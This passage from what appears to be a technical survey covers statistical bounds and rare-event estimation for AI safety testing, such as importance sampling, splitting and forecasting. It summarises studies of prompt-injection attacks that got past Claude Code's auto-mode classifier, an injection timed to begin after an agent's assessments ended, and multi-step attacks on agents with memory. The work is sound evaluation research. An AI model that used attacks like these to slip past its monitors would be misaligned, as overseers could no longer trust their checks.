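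Finding enough tasks and reviewing flagged runs are therefore greater obstacles than computing time. The developer would need 300 million independent, realistic tasks, whereas Kaur treats 100,000 independent trials as the limit of a feasible benchmark. A detector with a 0.1% false-alarm rate would also flag about 300,000 harmless runs, and people would have to review them without overlooking a real leak.

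### Similar trials count for less

Testers often write a few templates and generate many variations of each. If the assistant handles one variation safely, it will probably handle the others safely too, so each additional one provides less information than a new kind of email would. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of trials per group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. If the developer's 3,000 tasks came from 120 templates with 25 variations each, and ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 3.4. The test would be equivalent to about 880 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 0.34% instead of 0.1%.

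Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and recommends reporting the exact bound for the actual number of trials alongside a bound from a statistical model of the grouping. But such a model can't estimate ρ from a test with no violations, because all the results are the same. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of how often language models mention particular people, ran into this problem. It measured a design effect of about 6 on one outcome. But the standard regression methods failed for a group in which none of 600 responses contained the outcome, so the study reported the exact bound and the rule of three.

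The developer could estimate ρ from an earlier version of the assistant that did produce violations. A safer choice is to count each template as one trial. With 120 templates, the upper bound becomes 2.5%.

The choice of what counts as one trial can change the conclusion. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) found no false positives when it tested an AI evaluation procedure on 20 independent components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-positive rate. Counting each component separately under different conditions gives 54 clean results and a bound of 5.4%, but the paper reports this figure as descriptive only. If the tolerance had been 10% instead of 20%, the procedure would have failed with the 20 independent components as trials and passed with the 54 separate results.

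### Correcting for missed violations

If the detector recognises a share d of all violations, the rate of flagged violations is only d times the true rate. The upper bound therefore has to be divided by d:

corrected bound = (3/n) / d

If the test detects 80% of violations, 3,000 clean trials bound the violation rate at 0.125% instead of 0.1%. The private-data target would require about 375 million clean trials instead of 300 million.

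The detection rate is also an estimate. In the earlier example, the detector found 15 of 20 planted violations, which is consistent with a detection rate as low as 51%. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error for the detection rate and another 2.5% for the test itself. The corrected bound after 3,000 clean trials is 0.24%.

The correction applies only to violations similar to the planted ones. If the detector catches every copied password but misses every paraphrased secret, clean trials can't put an upper bound on the rate of paraphrased leaks, no matter how many are run.

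### Stopping rules, tuned thresholds and repairs

The exact bound assumes that the developer fixed the number of trials in advance. It still holds if the developer stops at the first violation and counts the test as failed. It becomes unreliable if the developer can start again and report only the attempt that had no violations.

Suppose the assistant has a violation rate of 1% and the developer tests it in batches of 300 tasks. Each batch has about a 5% chance of showing no violations. If the developer runs up to ten batches and reports the first clean one, there is about a 40% chance of getting a clean batch to report.

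*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) uses a test that stays valid however often the developer checks the results, like the betting method described earlier. The test compares a low reference rate p₀ with a higher rate q that the developer wants to rule out. The evidence starts at 1. Each clean trial multiplies it by (1 − p₀)/(1 − q), and each violation multiplies it by p₀/q. When it reaches 20, the developer can stop and rule out q with 95% confidence.

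With a reference rate of 2% and an excluded rate of 30%, nine clean tasks are enough if there are no violations, but the test needs at least 17 if there is one. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with a reference rate of 0.05% would take 5,987 clean trials, about twice as many as a test of fixed length, and each violation would add about 1,400 more. However, the developer would not have to start again after a single violation.

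Adjusting the system to fit the test can also make a clean result look better than it is. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues studied software that estimates customers' ages for shops selling restricted goods. They set its age threshold just above the highest estimate for anyone under 18 in the test, which guaranteed that the software would catch every minor in that test. They acknowledge that choosing the threshold after the test can make the software look too reliable.

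In one simulation, a sample of 60 under-18s led to a threshold of 23.4 years, but blocking everyone in a different sample of 600 required 26.9, so the lower threshold would have let through at least one person in the larger sample. An attack filter that the developer adjusts until it catches every test attack has the same problem, and only new attacks can show how well it works.

Repairs also make old results less useful. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of a repair to auto mode, a feature of the coding agent in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews each tool call. After Apollo Research found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo then retested it on attacks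 Anthropic had not seen.

The improved classifier stopped about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously stopped. Rerunning only the old failures would have shown the improvement but not the new errors. After a repair, the email assistant's developer should rerun the old tests to check for known faults, but count only new trials towards the upper bound.

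### Test inputs unlike real ones

Kaur shows that a test with zero violations places no limit on the violation rate in real use without some assumption connecting the two. Violations might occur only on a kind of input that almost never appears in the test but makes up nearly all real traffic.

The developer can limit the error by comparing how common each kind of input is in the test and in use. If no kind is more than w times as common in use as in the test, the violation rate in use is at most w times the test rate. Suppose emails with invoices make up 1% of the test but 20% of real mail, so w is 20. A bound of 0.1% from 3,000 clean trials then becomes 2%, because only about 30 of the trials involved an invoice.

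Public benchmarks can be a poor guide to ordinary use, as the earlier comparison with 9,089 real queries showed. Kaur found the mismatch both by comparing words and by using a language model to compare meanings. The two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, also differed from each other about as much as from the real queries, so combining them might not produce a representative test.

An attacker can deliberately create a mismatch between testing and use by waiting until the test is over. Singh ran 48 simulated assessments of a banking agent with no attack active, and the agent passed all of them. Activating a prompt injection afterwards caused violations in 96 of 192 tasks. When the same tasks were run without the injection, 191 finished, and the agent committed no violations in them. The assessments correctly measured how the agent behaved without an attack, but did not show how it would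 behave during one.

### From separate steps to a whole attack

Some attacks need several steps. An attacker might have to place an instruction in the assistant's memory, make the assistant open a private file and then have it send out the contents. Testers can start the assistant at each step and record whether the attacker completes that step, but the risk from a long attack also depends on what happens after a failed attempt.

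*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent fails all ten tests of each of four steps. The goal is to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing all four. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the test results support that limit for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the results support it for only ten attempts.

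In the worst plausible case, each step has about an 8.8% chance of success, so the chance of completing four in a row is about 0.006%. If a failure erases all progress, 169 attempts leave 166 places where an unbroken run of four could begin, so the chance of getting such a run is about 1% (166 × 0.006%). If progress survives failures, the agent needs only one success at each step, in order, which can happen in many more ways. An email assistant with long-term memory could let an attacker keep progress between attempts.

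The calculation assumes that no step is ever easier in a real attack than it was in the test, whatever happened in earlier steps. A limit on each step's average chance of success would not be enough. Suppose a hidden setting makes every step succeed for 1% of users and fail for everyone else. Each step then succeeds 1% of the time on average, but the chance of completing two steps is also 1%, not the 0.01% that independent steps would give.

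### Claude Code's auto mode: no successes in 720 attempts

The same article about auto mode reports a test by Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. The evaluator prepared 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. In a real setting, a successful attack could have led to data theft or fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on.

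The upper bound depends on how similar the ten runs of a scenario are:

| Assumption about repeated runs | Effective number of trials | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent (ρ = 0) | 720 | 0.4% |
| Partly related (ρ = 0.5) | 131 | 2.3% |
| Always the same result (ρ = 1) | 72 | 4.1% |

Repeated runs help reveal attacks that succeed only some of the time. But a claim about new scenarios should use the figure of about 4% unless there is evidence that the runs are less closely related.

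In the same test, 5.83% of the attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with a similar automatic review, and 19.03% succeeded without it. The attacks and the detector therefore worked on at least one system, although the test might still have been too weak to expose a more resistant one. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 rather than the models in the test, so the result does not cover attackers who adapt to those models.

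The test result also provides little evidence about how much auto mode contributed. Without auto mode, the Claude models had an average attack success rate of 0.09%. If attempts were independent, an unprotected model with that rate would resist all 720 attempts about 52% of the time. In a separate experiment, human reviewers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% (937 of 1,053), but still let about one in nine through.

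Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that people still review important changes. The upper bounds above cover only attacks like those in the 72 scenarios, with the same access and level of adaptation. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher later succeeded in attacking Opus 5 in auto mode.

### Zeros in developers' reports

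Anthropic published enough detail for readers to calculate these bounds, but other reports of zero often leave it out. Singh looked for zero or near-zero results in documents that eight AI developers published between January 2025 and August 2026, and selected one claim per developer where possible. Three of the claims included a count. The last column adds the upper bound that each count would give if its trials were independent and representative:

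| Developer and model | Reported result | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 runs of one research task | 26% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 reverse-engineering tasks solved, with 30 attempts at each | 53% |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 hacking challenges solved, with repeated attempts at each | 21% |

OpenAI's bound applies to repeated runs of a single task, so it gives no information about other tasks. The other two bounds apply to the share of similar tasks that a model could solve with several attempts, but the tasks tested were not a random sample. All three results are compatible with a model that succeeds fairly often.

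Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft did not give the number of trials behind their claims. Microsoft, for example, reported a 0% rate of self-harm defects for its Phi-4-Mini model. Without the number of trials and the rounding rule, readers cannot tell whether that means no defects in 50 trials or four in 1,000. Singh found no suitable document from Mistral, the eighth developer.

The audit looked for zeros and used only one claim per developer, so it cannot show how common such reports are. A developer might also have published the missing denominator elsewhere. However, Kaur found a similar problem in a preliminary review of nine public disclosures. Only one result gave exact numbers of both harmful responses and trials, and no document reported how closely related its trials were.

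### What a report of a clean test must state

Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes the kind of trial, the exact counts, the similarity of related trials and the upper bound. Reports also need to describe the detector's miss rate and the stopping rule, because either can change the bound. A report on the email assistant's dosing advice might contain:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
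| System and claim | The exact version of the assistant, with the written definition of dosing advice |
| Result | No flagged replies in 500,000 tasks |
| Independence | Each task comes from a different user and runs once |
| Detection rate | At least 80%, at 97.5% confidence, from planted replies |
| Stopping rule | The developer fixed the number of tasks in advance and discarded no earlier tests of this version |
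| Source of inputs | A random sample of recent ordinary requests |
| Upper bound | 9.2 violations per million tasks, at 95% confidence |
| Not covered | Users who deliberately try to obtain dosing advice |

This result would meet the developer's limit of ten dosing replies per million tasks for ordinary requests. A similar report on private data could not support the target of 1 in 100 million. When no feasible test can reach a target, Kaur recommends saying so plainly and naming the other evidence behind the claim.

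## Estimating probabilities too small to observe

A model that refuses a harmful request once may comply if someone repeats the request often enough. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models whose parameters anyone can download, without disguising the requests in any way. They first generated one answer to each request by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each at temperature 1. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced at least one harmful answer:

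| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B. After about 1,000 samples per request, the order reversed, so a comparison between two models can depend on how many times the tester samples each request.

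The figures for 10,000 samples also depend heavily on the judge, a small language model that scored every answer. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, a perfectly safe model would appear to give at least one harmful answer to about 63% of the requests. The much lower figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge's error rate is lower, at least on that model's answers.

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute and cannot measure rates far below 1 in 10,000. Supporting the email assistant's private-data target of 1 in 100 million by plain counting would take about 300 million clean tasks. Rare-event estimation can estimate such rates from far fewer runs, but it relies on stronger assumptions.

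### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes violations common and then corrects for having done so. The tester generates replies with a proposal model, a version of the original that misbehaves more often. Each violation then counts for less, in proportion to how much likelier the proposal made it. If p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of reply y under the original model and the proposal, and h(y) is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k replies is:

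estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)

Suppose a particular email leads the assistant to give dosing advice in one reply out of 10,000. A plain test of 500 replies would find no violations about 95% of the time. A proposal that gives dosing advice in 20% of its replies would produce about 100 violations in 500. If the assistant is 2,000 times less likely than the proposal to write each of those replies, each has a weight of 0.0005, and the estimated rate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

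The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as the proposal can produce every violation the original can. How much the estimate varies between repetitions depends on the proposal. Angell and colleagues create their proposal by steering the original model, which means shifting its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing text. Stronger steering produces more violations but makes the weights more uneven, which makes the estimate less stable. They therefore blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, and switch to the original alone after a certain number of tokens. They chose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

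Using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, the method produced estimates that matched those from plain sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in response to ordinary questions, and its advantage was greatest when the behaviour was rare. However, the main comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples had produced no harmful answer, because these provided no reference rate, so it did not test the method on the very low rates that plain sampling cannot measure.

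Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested importance sampling on more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion. They create the proposal distribution by changing the model's parameters instead of steering the model. Training needs a smooth score for how close an output comes to the event, but no examples of the event itself. A second term in the training objective keeps the proposal close to the original model, and becomes stronger when a few samples start to dominate the importance weights.

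In the settings where the true probabilities were easiest to verify, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, including the computing time for training. With GPT-2 Small and 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate, on average across events this rare. This is impressive for so few samples, but the range is still wide. For a true rate of 1 in 100 million, it runs from about 1 in 1.6 billion to 1 in 6 million.

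### Violations that the proposal rarely produces

A proposal can produce one kind of violation often and another almost never. Suppose the assistant leaks a private appointment by quoting it in 1 reply per million and by paraphrasing it in 9 replies per million, so the true leak rate is 1 in 100,000. The proposal quotes the appointment in 20% of its replies but paraphrases it in only 1 reply per 100 million.

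A test of 1,000 replies from this proposal will contain about 200 quotations and almost certainly no paraphrases. Its estimate will be close to 1 in a million, a tenth of the true rate. Repeating the test will give nearly the same answer, which will make the estimate look reliable. About once in 100,000 tests, a paraphrase will turn up with a weight of 900 and push the estimate to around 90%. These rare high estimates make the average over all tests correct, even though almost every individual test underestimates the rate.

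Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. It gets worse as replies get longer, because a reply's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the original model makes each token of a 100-token reply 10% more likely than the proposal does, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Splitting breaks a rare event into a series of levels, each fairly likely once a run has reached the one before. If L₁ to Lₘ are increasingly severe levels, and Lₘ is the violation itself, then:

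P(violation) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × … × P(Lₘ | Lₘ₋₁)

If there are six levels and a tenth of runs pass each one, the violation rate is 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million. To estimate this for the email assistant, the developer would:

1. Run 1,000 random tasks and score how close each reply comes to dosing advice.
2. Keep the 100 tasks with the highest scores, and set the first level at the lowest score among them.
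3. Make small random changes to those tasks to get 1,000 new ones that still reach that level.
4. Repeat until some of the replies contain dosing advice, then multiply the shares that passed each level.

The random changes must preserve how often each kind of task occurs among those that reach the level. Testers usually ensure this with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which accepts or rejects each change according to a fixed rule.

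Six levels of 1,000 runs make 6,000 runs. If the runs at each level were independent, the estimate would have a standard error of about 23%. Plain counting would need about 18 million runs to be as precise. Real runs are less informative because many are variations of the same task. Errors in the same direction also accumulate across levels, so if the estimate for each level is 10% too low, the final result is too low by almost half.

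Splitting also depends on near misses. An assistant that fails only on one exact trigger may reply normally to every similar email, so the scores would never lead the search towards the trigger.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied splitting to prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive replies. Their method, RareTrap, needs only the model's replies, so it works on commercial models that outsiders cannot inspect. They tested it on ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and obtained estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. Reply length is a convenient score because a reply of 2,000 tokens is closer to one of 4,000 than a reply of 50 is, but how to score a reply that nearly leaks a password is less obvious.

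RareTrap estimates probabilities over artificial prompts. The software draws a random point in an abstract space and converts it into a string of tokens using another model's vocabulary. The estimates varied substantially depending on which model supplied the vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore present them as a controlled way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

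### Weighted Ensemble: splitting during generation

Splitting can also follow a reply as the model writes it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many replies to the same prompt and periodically shift effort towards the unfinished ones that seem likeliest to end in a violation. All the text comes from the original model, so there is no proposal to build. A small example shows how the weights work:

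1. The original model starts 1,000 replies, each with a weight of 0.001.
2. After 20 tokens, the software sorts them into groups. Suppose 990 look harmless and 10 look risky, so the groups have total weights of 0.99 and 0.01.
3. The software redraws 500 replies from each group, copying some and dropping others. Each harmless-looking reply now has a weight of 0.99/500, and each risky one has a weight of 0.01/500, or 0.00002.
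4. The model continues all 1,000 replies, and the software can regroup them several more times.
5. At the end, the estimate is the total weight of the replies that contain a violation. If 25 of the risky replies do, and none of the others, the estimate is 25 × 0.00002 = 0.0005.

The estimate is unbiased however the software forms the groups, because redrawing preserves each group's total weight. Poor groups only make it less precise. The software can group replies by scoring the unfinished text for signs of the violation, though a few opening words rarely show how a reply will end. Liu and colleagues got better results by grouping replies by the model's activations at first and switching to the score later.

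They tested the method on a small story-writing model, using a prompt that led to a toxic story about 12 times in a million. Each method generated 14,336 samples per run, and the results cover 40 runs. The first row below follows from the reference rate, and all rates are per million:

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs with an estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
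| Plain sampling (calculated) | 12.4 | 29 | 84% |
| Importance sampling with a steered model | 16.7 | 37 | 10.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, score only | 18.6 | 48 | 5.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 12.9 | 20 | 2.9% |

The last row shows the most precise of several variants. It needs about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision, a modest gain. Importance sampling rarely returned zero, but its estimates varied more than those from plain sampling would have, so an estimate above zero is not necessarily more accurate.

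The average estimates do not show which method is closest to the truth. The reference rate is based on only 13 toxic stories in about a million ordinary samples. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 21 per million and includes every average in the table.

Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of a violation changes after the test. On another prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the score at which an output counted as toxic and reused the samples they already had. The reference rate rose to 289 per million. Weighted Ensemble with activations gave estimates of 285 to 295, while the two methods that bias generation towards the original event gave 113 and 121. A developer who broadened the definition of dosing advice and reused old importance samples could underestimate the rate in the same way.

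### Estimating from internal activations

All these methods except RareTrap estimate the chance of a violation on a fixed input. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead studied the chance of an output across random inputs. They fed random text to tiny language models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often each model's most probable next token would be a particular rare one. They used about 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

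Some of Wu and Hilton's methods used importance sampling over inputs. These methods have to find inputs that produce the rare token, which may be impossible in practice. As an extreme case, they describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search would find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

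Their alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, never needs to find such an input:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record its final activations, from which it calculates a score for every possible next token.
2. Split each set of activations into two parts, a and b, so that the parts are uncorrelated across the sample.
3. Combine every a with every b, including parts from different inputs, which gives n² artificial sets of activations.
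4. Calculate the share of these combinations in which the rare token gets the highest score.

With 65,536 inputs, this produces about 4.3 billion combinations. A shortcut based on sorting avoids having to check them one by one.

The method assumes that a and b are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated. Suppose the rare token appears only when both a and b have extreme values, and each is extreme on one input in 1,000. If they were independent, the token would appear on one input in a million. If the extremes always occurred together, the rate would be 1 in 1,000, and if they never did, it would be zero. Both cases are possible even when the correlation is zero, because correlation measures the overall relationship between a and b, not just how their extremes coincide.

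Importance sampling was more accurate than quadratic logit decomposition in these experiments, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still see promise in using activations, partly because a model might behave well only when it recognises a test. A tester could define an input distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some small probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output without finding the input that causes it.

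*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) presents GA-AMLS, a method that combines activations with splitting. For each set of activations, it measures how far the rare token is from having the highest score. It keeps the closest sets, varies them and raises the threshold until the rare token has the highest score. It draws activations from a fitted distribution that allows more extreme values than a normal distribution.

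This avoids combining parts of different activations as if they were independent, but the fitted distribution may still be wrong, and some of the activations it generates may not correspond to any possible text. The method has been tested only in the same way as its predecessors, on single tokens, random inputs and models of one to four layers. Nobody has shown that it can estimate how often a large model leaks a secret over a whole task.

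### Forecasting from a small test to large-scale use

The email assistant's violation rate on one email may be a poor guide to its rate on another. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For a request about making someone feel inferior, Phi-4's estimated probability was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the riskiest rewording. Plain sampling could not confirm the lower figure, but the riskiest rewordings did produce harmful answers sooner, as the estimates predicted.

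Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the riskiest query in a large set from a much smaller one. They begin with each query's own violation probability p, which they call its elicitation probability. They then:

1. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, where the share is the fraction of queries that score at least ψ.
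4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives the expected score of the riskiest of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. The upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes, and the line is straight for one of them, the Gumbel distribution.

If the line holds, −ln p for the riskiest query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest email in 100 has a violation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, so the forecast for the riskiest email in 10,000 is 10⁻⁴·⁵, or about 1 in 32,000. For the riskiest in a million, it is roughly 1 in 340. Small errors in the test can grow considerably in the forecast. If the first probability had been 10⁻⁷·⁵,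 the forecast for a million emails would be about 1 in 1,200.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Anthropic models from 2024. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50 because some misses were very large. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

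The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies, 75% of the forecasts correctly predicted whether more than half of the replies to the riskiest query would contain harmful instructions.

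The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries and assumed that later queries came from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues note that this assumption may fail if attackers adapt their queries to the model.

Importance sampling can supply the elicitation probabilities for this kind of forecast, as Angell and colleagues demonstrated. If F(τ) is the share of test queries whose risk is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is:

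1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one test query in 1,000 exceeds τ, at least one of 5,000 new queries will exceed it about 99% of the time. Predictions made from 30% of the reworded requests were accurate for the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because the second set was little more than twice as large as the first. The split was also random, so almost every request in the second set would have had other versions of itself in the first.

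Forecasting is especially useful when causing violations would be dangerous. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that importance sampling and splitting deliberately produce many failures during testing. It proposes training an agent so that its worst performance on many tasks can be accurately predicted from its performance on a few. Such an agent would be easier to assess, though not necessarily safer.

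### What each method needs and how it fails

A developer who builds the email assistant on a commercial model may be able to see only the model's replies. The developer then cannot steer the model, change its parameters or read its activations.

| Method | What varies | Access needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Replies to one input | Model parameters | The proposal rarely produces some kinds of violation |
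| Weighted Ensemble | Replies to one input | Ability to continue unfinished replies, and preferably activations | Unfinished replies give no sign of how they will end |
| RareTrap | Artificial prompts | Replies only | The prompts do not resemble real ones |
| Quadratic logit decomposition and GA-AMLS | Random inputs | Activations | Wrong assumptions about how activations vary |
| Extreme-value forecasting | Inputs from one distribution | Many replies per input, or token probabilities | Real inputs differ from the test, or the tail has another shape |

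A judge's errors can also affect any of them. In importance sampling, if the judge wrongly flags a harmless reply that the original model often writes, that reply has a high weight and can outweigh hundreds of real violations. In the dosing example, each real violation had a weight of 0.0005, so one false alarm with a weight of 1 would count as much as 2,000 real violations. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that the judge fails to recognise.

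### Choosing a method by the cost of underestimating

An estimate that is ten times too low is more dangerous than one that is ten times too high. If the developer estimates a leak rate of 1 in 100 million but the true rate is 1 in 10 million, the lifetime risk is 9.5% instead of the tolerated 1%. An overestimate may cause only an unnecessary delay.

To compare methods, researchers use a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each error. Ordinary squared error is unsuitable because the difference between 1 in a million and 1 in a billion is tiny in absolute terms. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true rate p to the estimate e:

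loss = p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and importance sampling over inputs often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite penalties by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. A developer testing a real product can't do this, because the true rate is what they are trying to estimate.

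Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates:

loss = ∫ₚᵉ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small number ε keeps the loss finite. A higher α penalises underestimates more. At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor give about the same loss, and α = 2 with ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The losses are weighted when averaged over events so that the more common events do not dominate.

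Which method did better depended on α. With α = 1.5, GA-AMLS did better than quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. With α = 2, quadratic logit decomposition did better, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. A developer for whom a leak is 100 times as bad as a delay might reasonably prefer the less accurate but more pessimistic method. But a method that tends to overestimate the probabilities of single tokens in tiny models may not do the same for leaks from an email assistant.

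### Why an estimate is not an upper bound

An estimate from importance sampling does not account for violations that never appeared in the sample, whereas the upper bound from plain counting does. Even an unbiased method can underestimate the true rate almost every time, as in the example of the paraphrased appointment. Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are "not certified bounds" on harmful behaviour.

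A tester could try to get a bound from importance sampling by drawing each whole reply from either the original model or the proposal, with equal probability. No reply would then have a weight above 2. By the rule of three, if some kind of violation never appears in n replies, its probability under the mixture is at most about 3/n. Its probability under the original model is therefore at most about 6/n, twice the bound from n ordinary samples. The proposal lets testers measure known kinds of violation with far fewer samples, but it does not improve the bound for unknown kinds.

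Estimates are more useful for rejecting a claim that a behaviour is very rare than for supporting one. If importance sampling gives a leak rate of 1 in 10,000, the developer can read the leaked messages and check their probabilities under the original model. But an estimate of 1 in a billion might mean that leaks are extremely rare, or that the method missed the most common kind.

A positive control can reveal such misses if it leaks often enough to measure the rate by counting. If the method estimates a rate of 1 in a million when the known rate is 1 in 10,000, its estimates for the real assistant deserve little trust. A method that passes this check may still fail at 1 in 100 million, because leaks that rare could differ in kind from common ones.

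## Combining proofs, searches and bounds into one claim

The email assistant's target for private data is at most one leak in 100 million tasks. This is too strict to verify by plain testing, and rare-event estimates cannot certify it. But if a proof rules out leaks in most tasks, the developer only has to test the rest.

### Proving most cases and sampling the remainder

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines proof and sampling for ordinary programs. One of its examples is a small safety monitor whose input is a whole number x, with each value 10% less likely than the one before. The monitor always works when x is below 50. From 50 upwards, it fails if x meets a further condition, which may be too complicated for a solver (a program that reasons about logical formulas) to analyse.

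A solver working alone would get stuck on that condition. Random testing would waste most of its runs, because only about 0.57% of inputs are 50 or more. Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, uses the solver to prove that the monitor never fails below 50, then samples only from 50 upwards. If w is the probability that an input falls in the unproved region R, and p_R is the failure rate inside it, then:

total failure rate = w × p_R

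If 1,000 inputs from the region produce no failures, the rule of three limits p_R to 0.3%. The total failure rate is then at most 0.0057 × 0.003, or about 17 in a million. Random testing of all inputs would need about 175,000 runs without a failure to establish the same bound.

DiSE can divide a program's inputs into many regions, and it splits the possible error in its estimate into two parts:

error ≤ Σ wᵢhᵢ (sampled regions) + Σ wⱼ (unresolved regions)

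A region that the solver has settled adds no error. A sampled region adds wᵢhᵢ, where wᵢ is the region's probability and hᵢ is the margin of error for the failure rate inside it. An unresolved region, which DiSE has neither proved nor sampled, adds its whole probability, because the program might fail on all of it or none of it. In the monitor example, the unresolved region adds 0.57% after the solver's proof. Once sampling starts there, the region adds wᵢhᵢ instead, which shrinks with each run.

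On 126 programs from a software verification competition, DiSE found the exact failure rate for 59. A solver-only version did so for 51, and plain sampling for none. But plain sampling had the smaller typical margin of error, 0.05 percentage points against 0.3, so combining the two mainly helps when failures are rare and confined to a small region.

DiSE needs a deterministic program, whole-number inputs and a known input distribution, so it cannot analyse a language model. For the email assistant, the proof has to come from the software around the model, but the formula still applies.

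### From 300 million trials to 300,000

If the tolerated failure rate is τ, the number of clean trials needed inside the unproved region is:

n_R = 3w / τ

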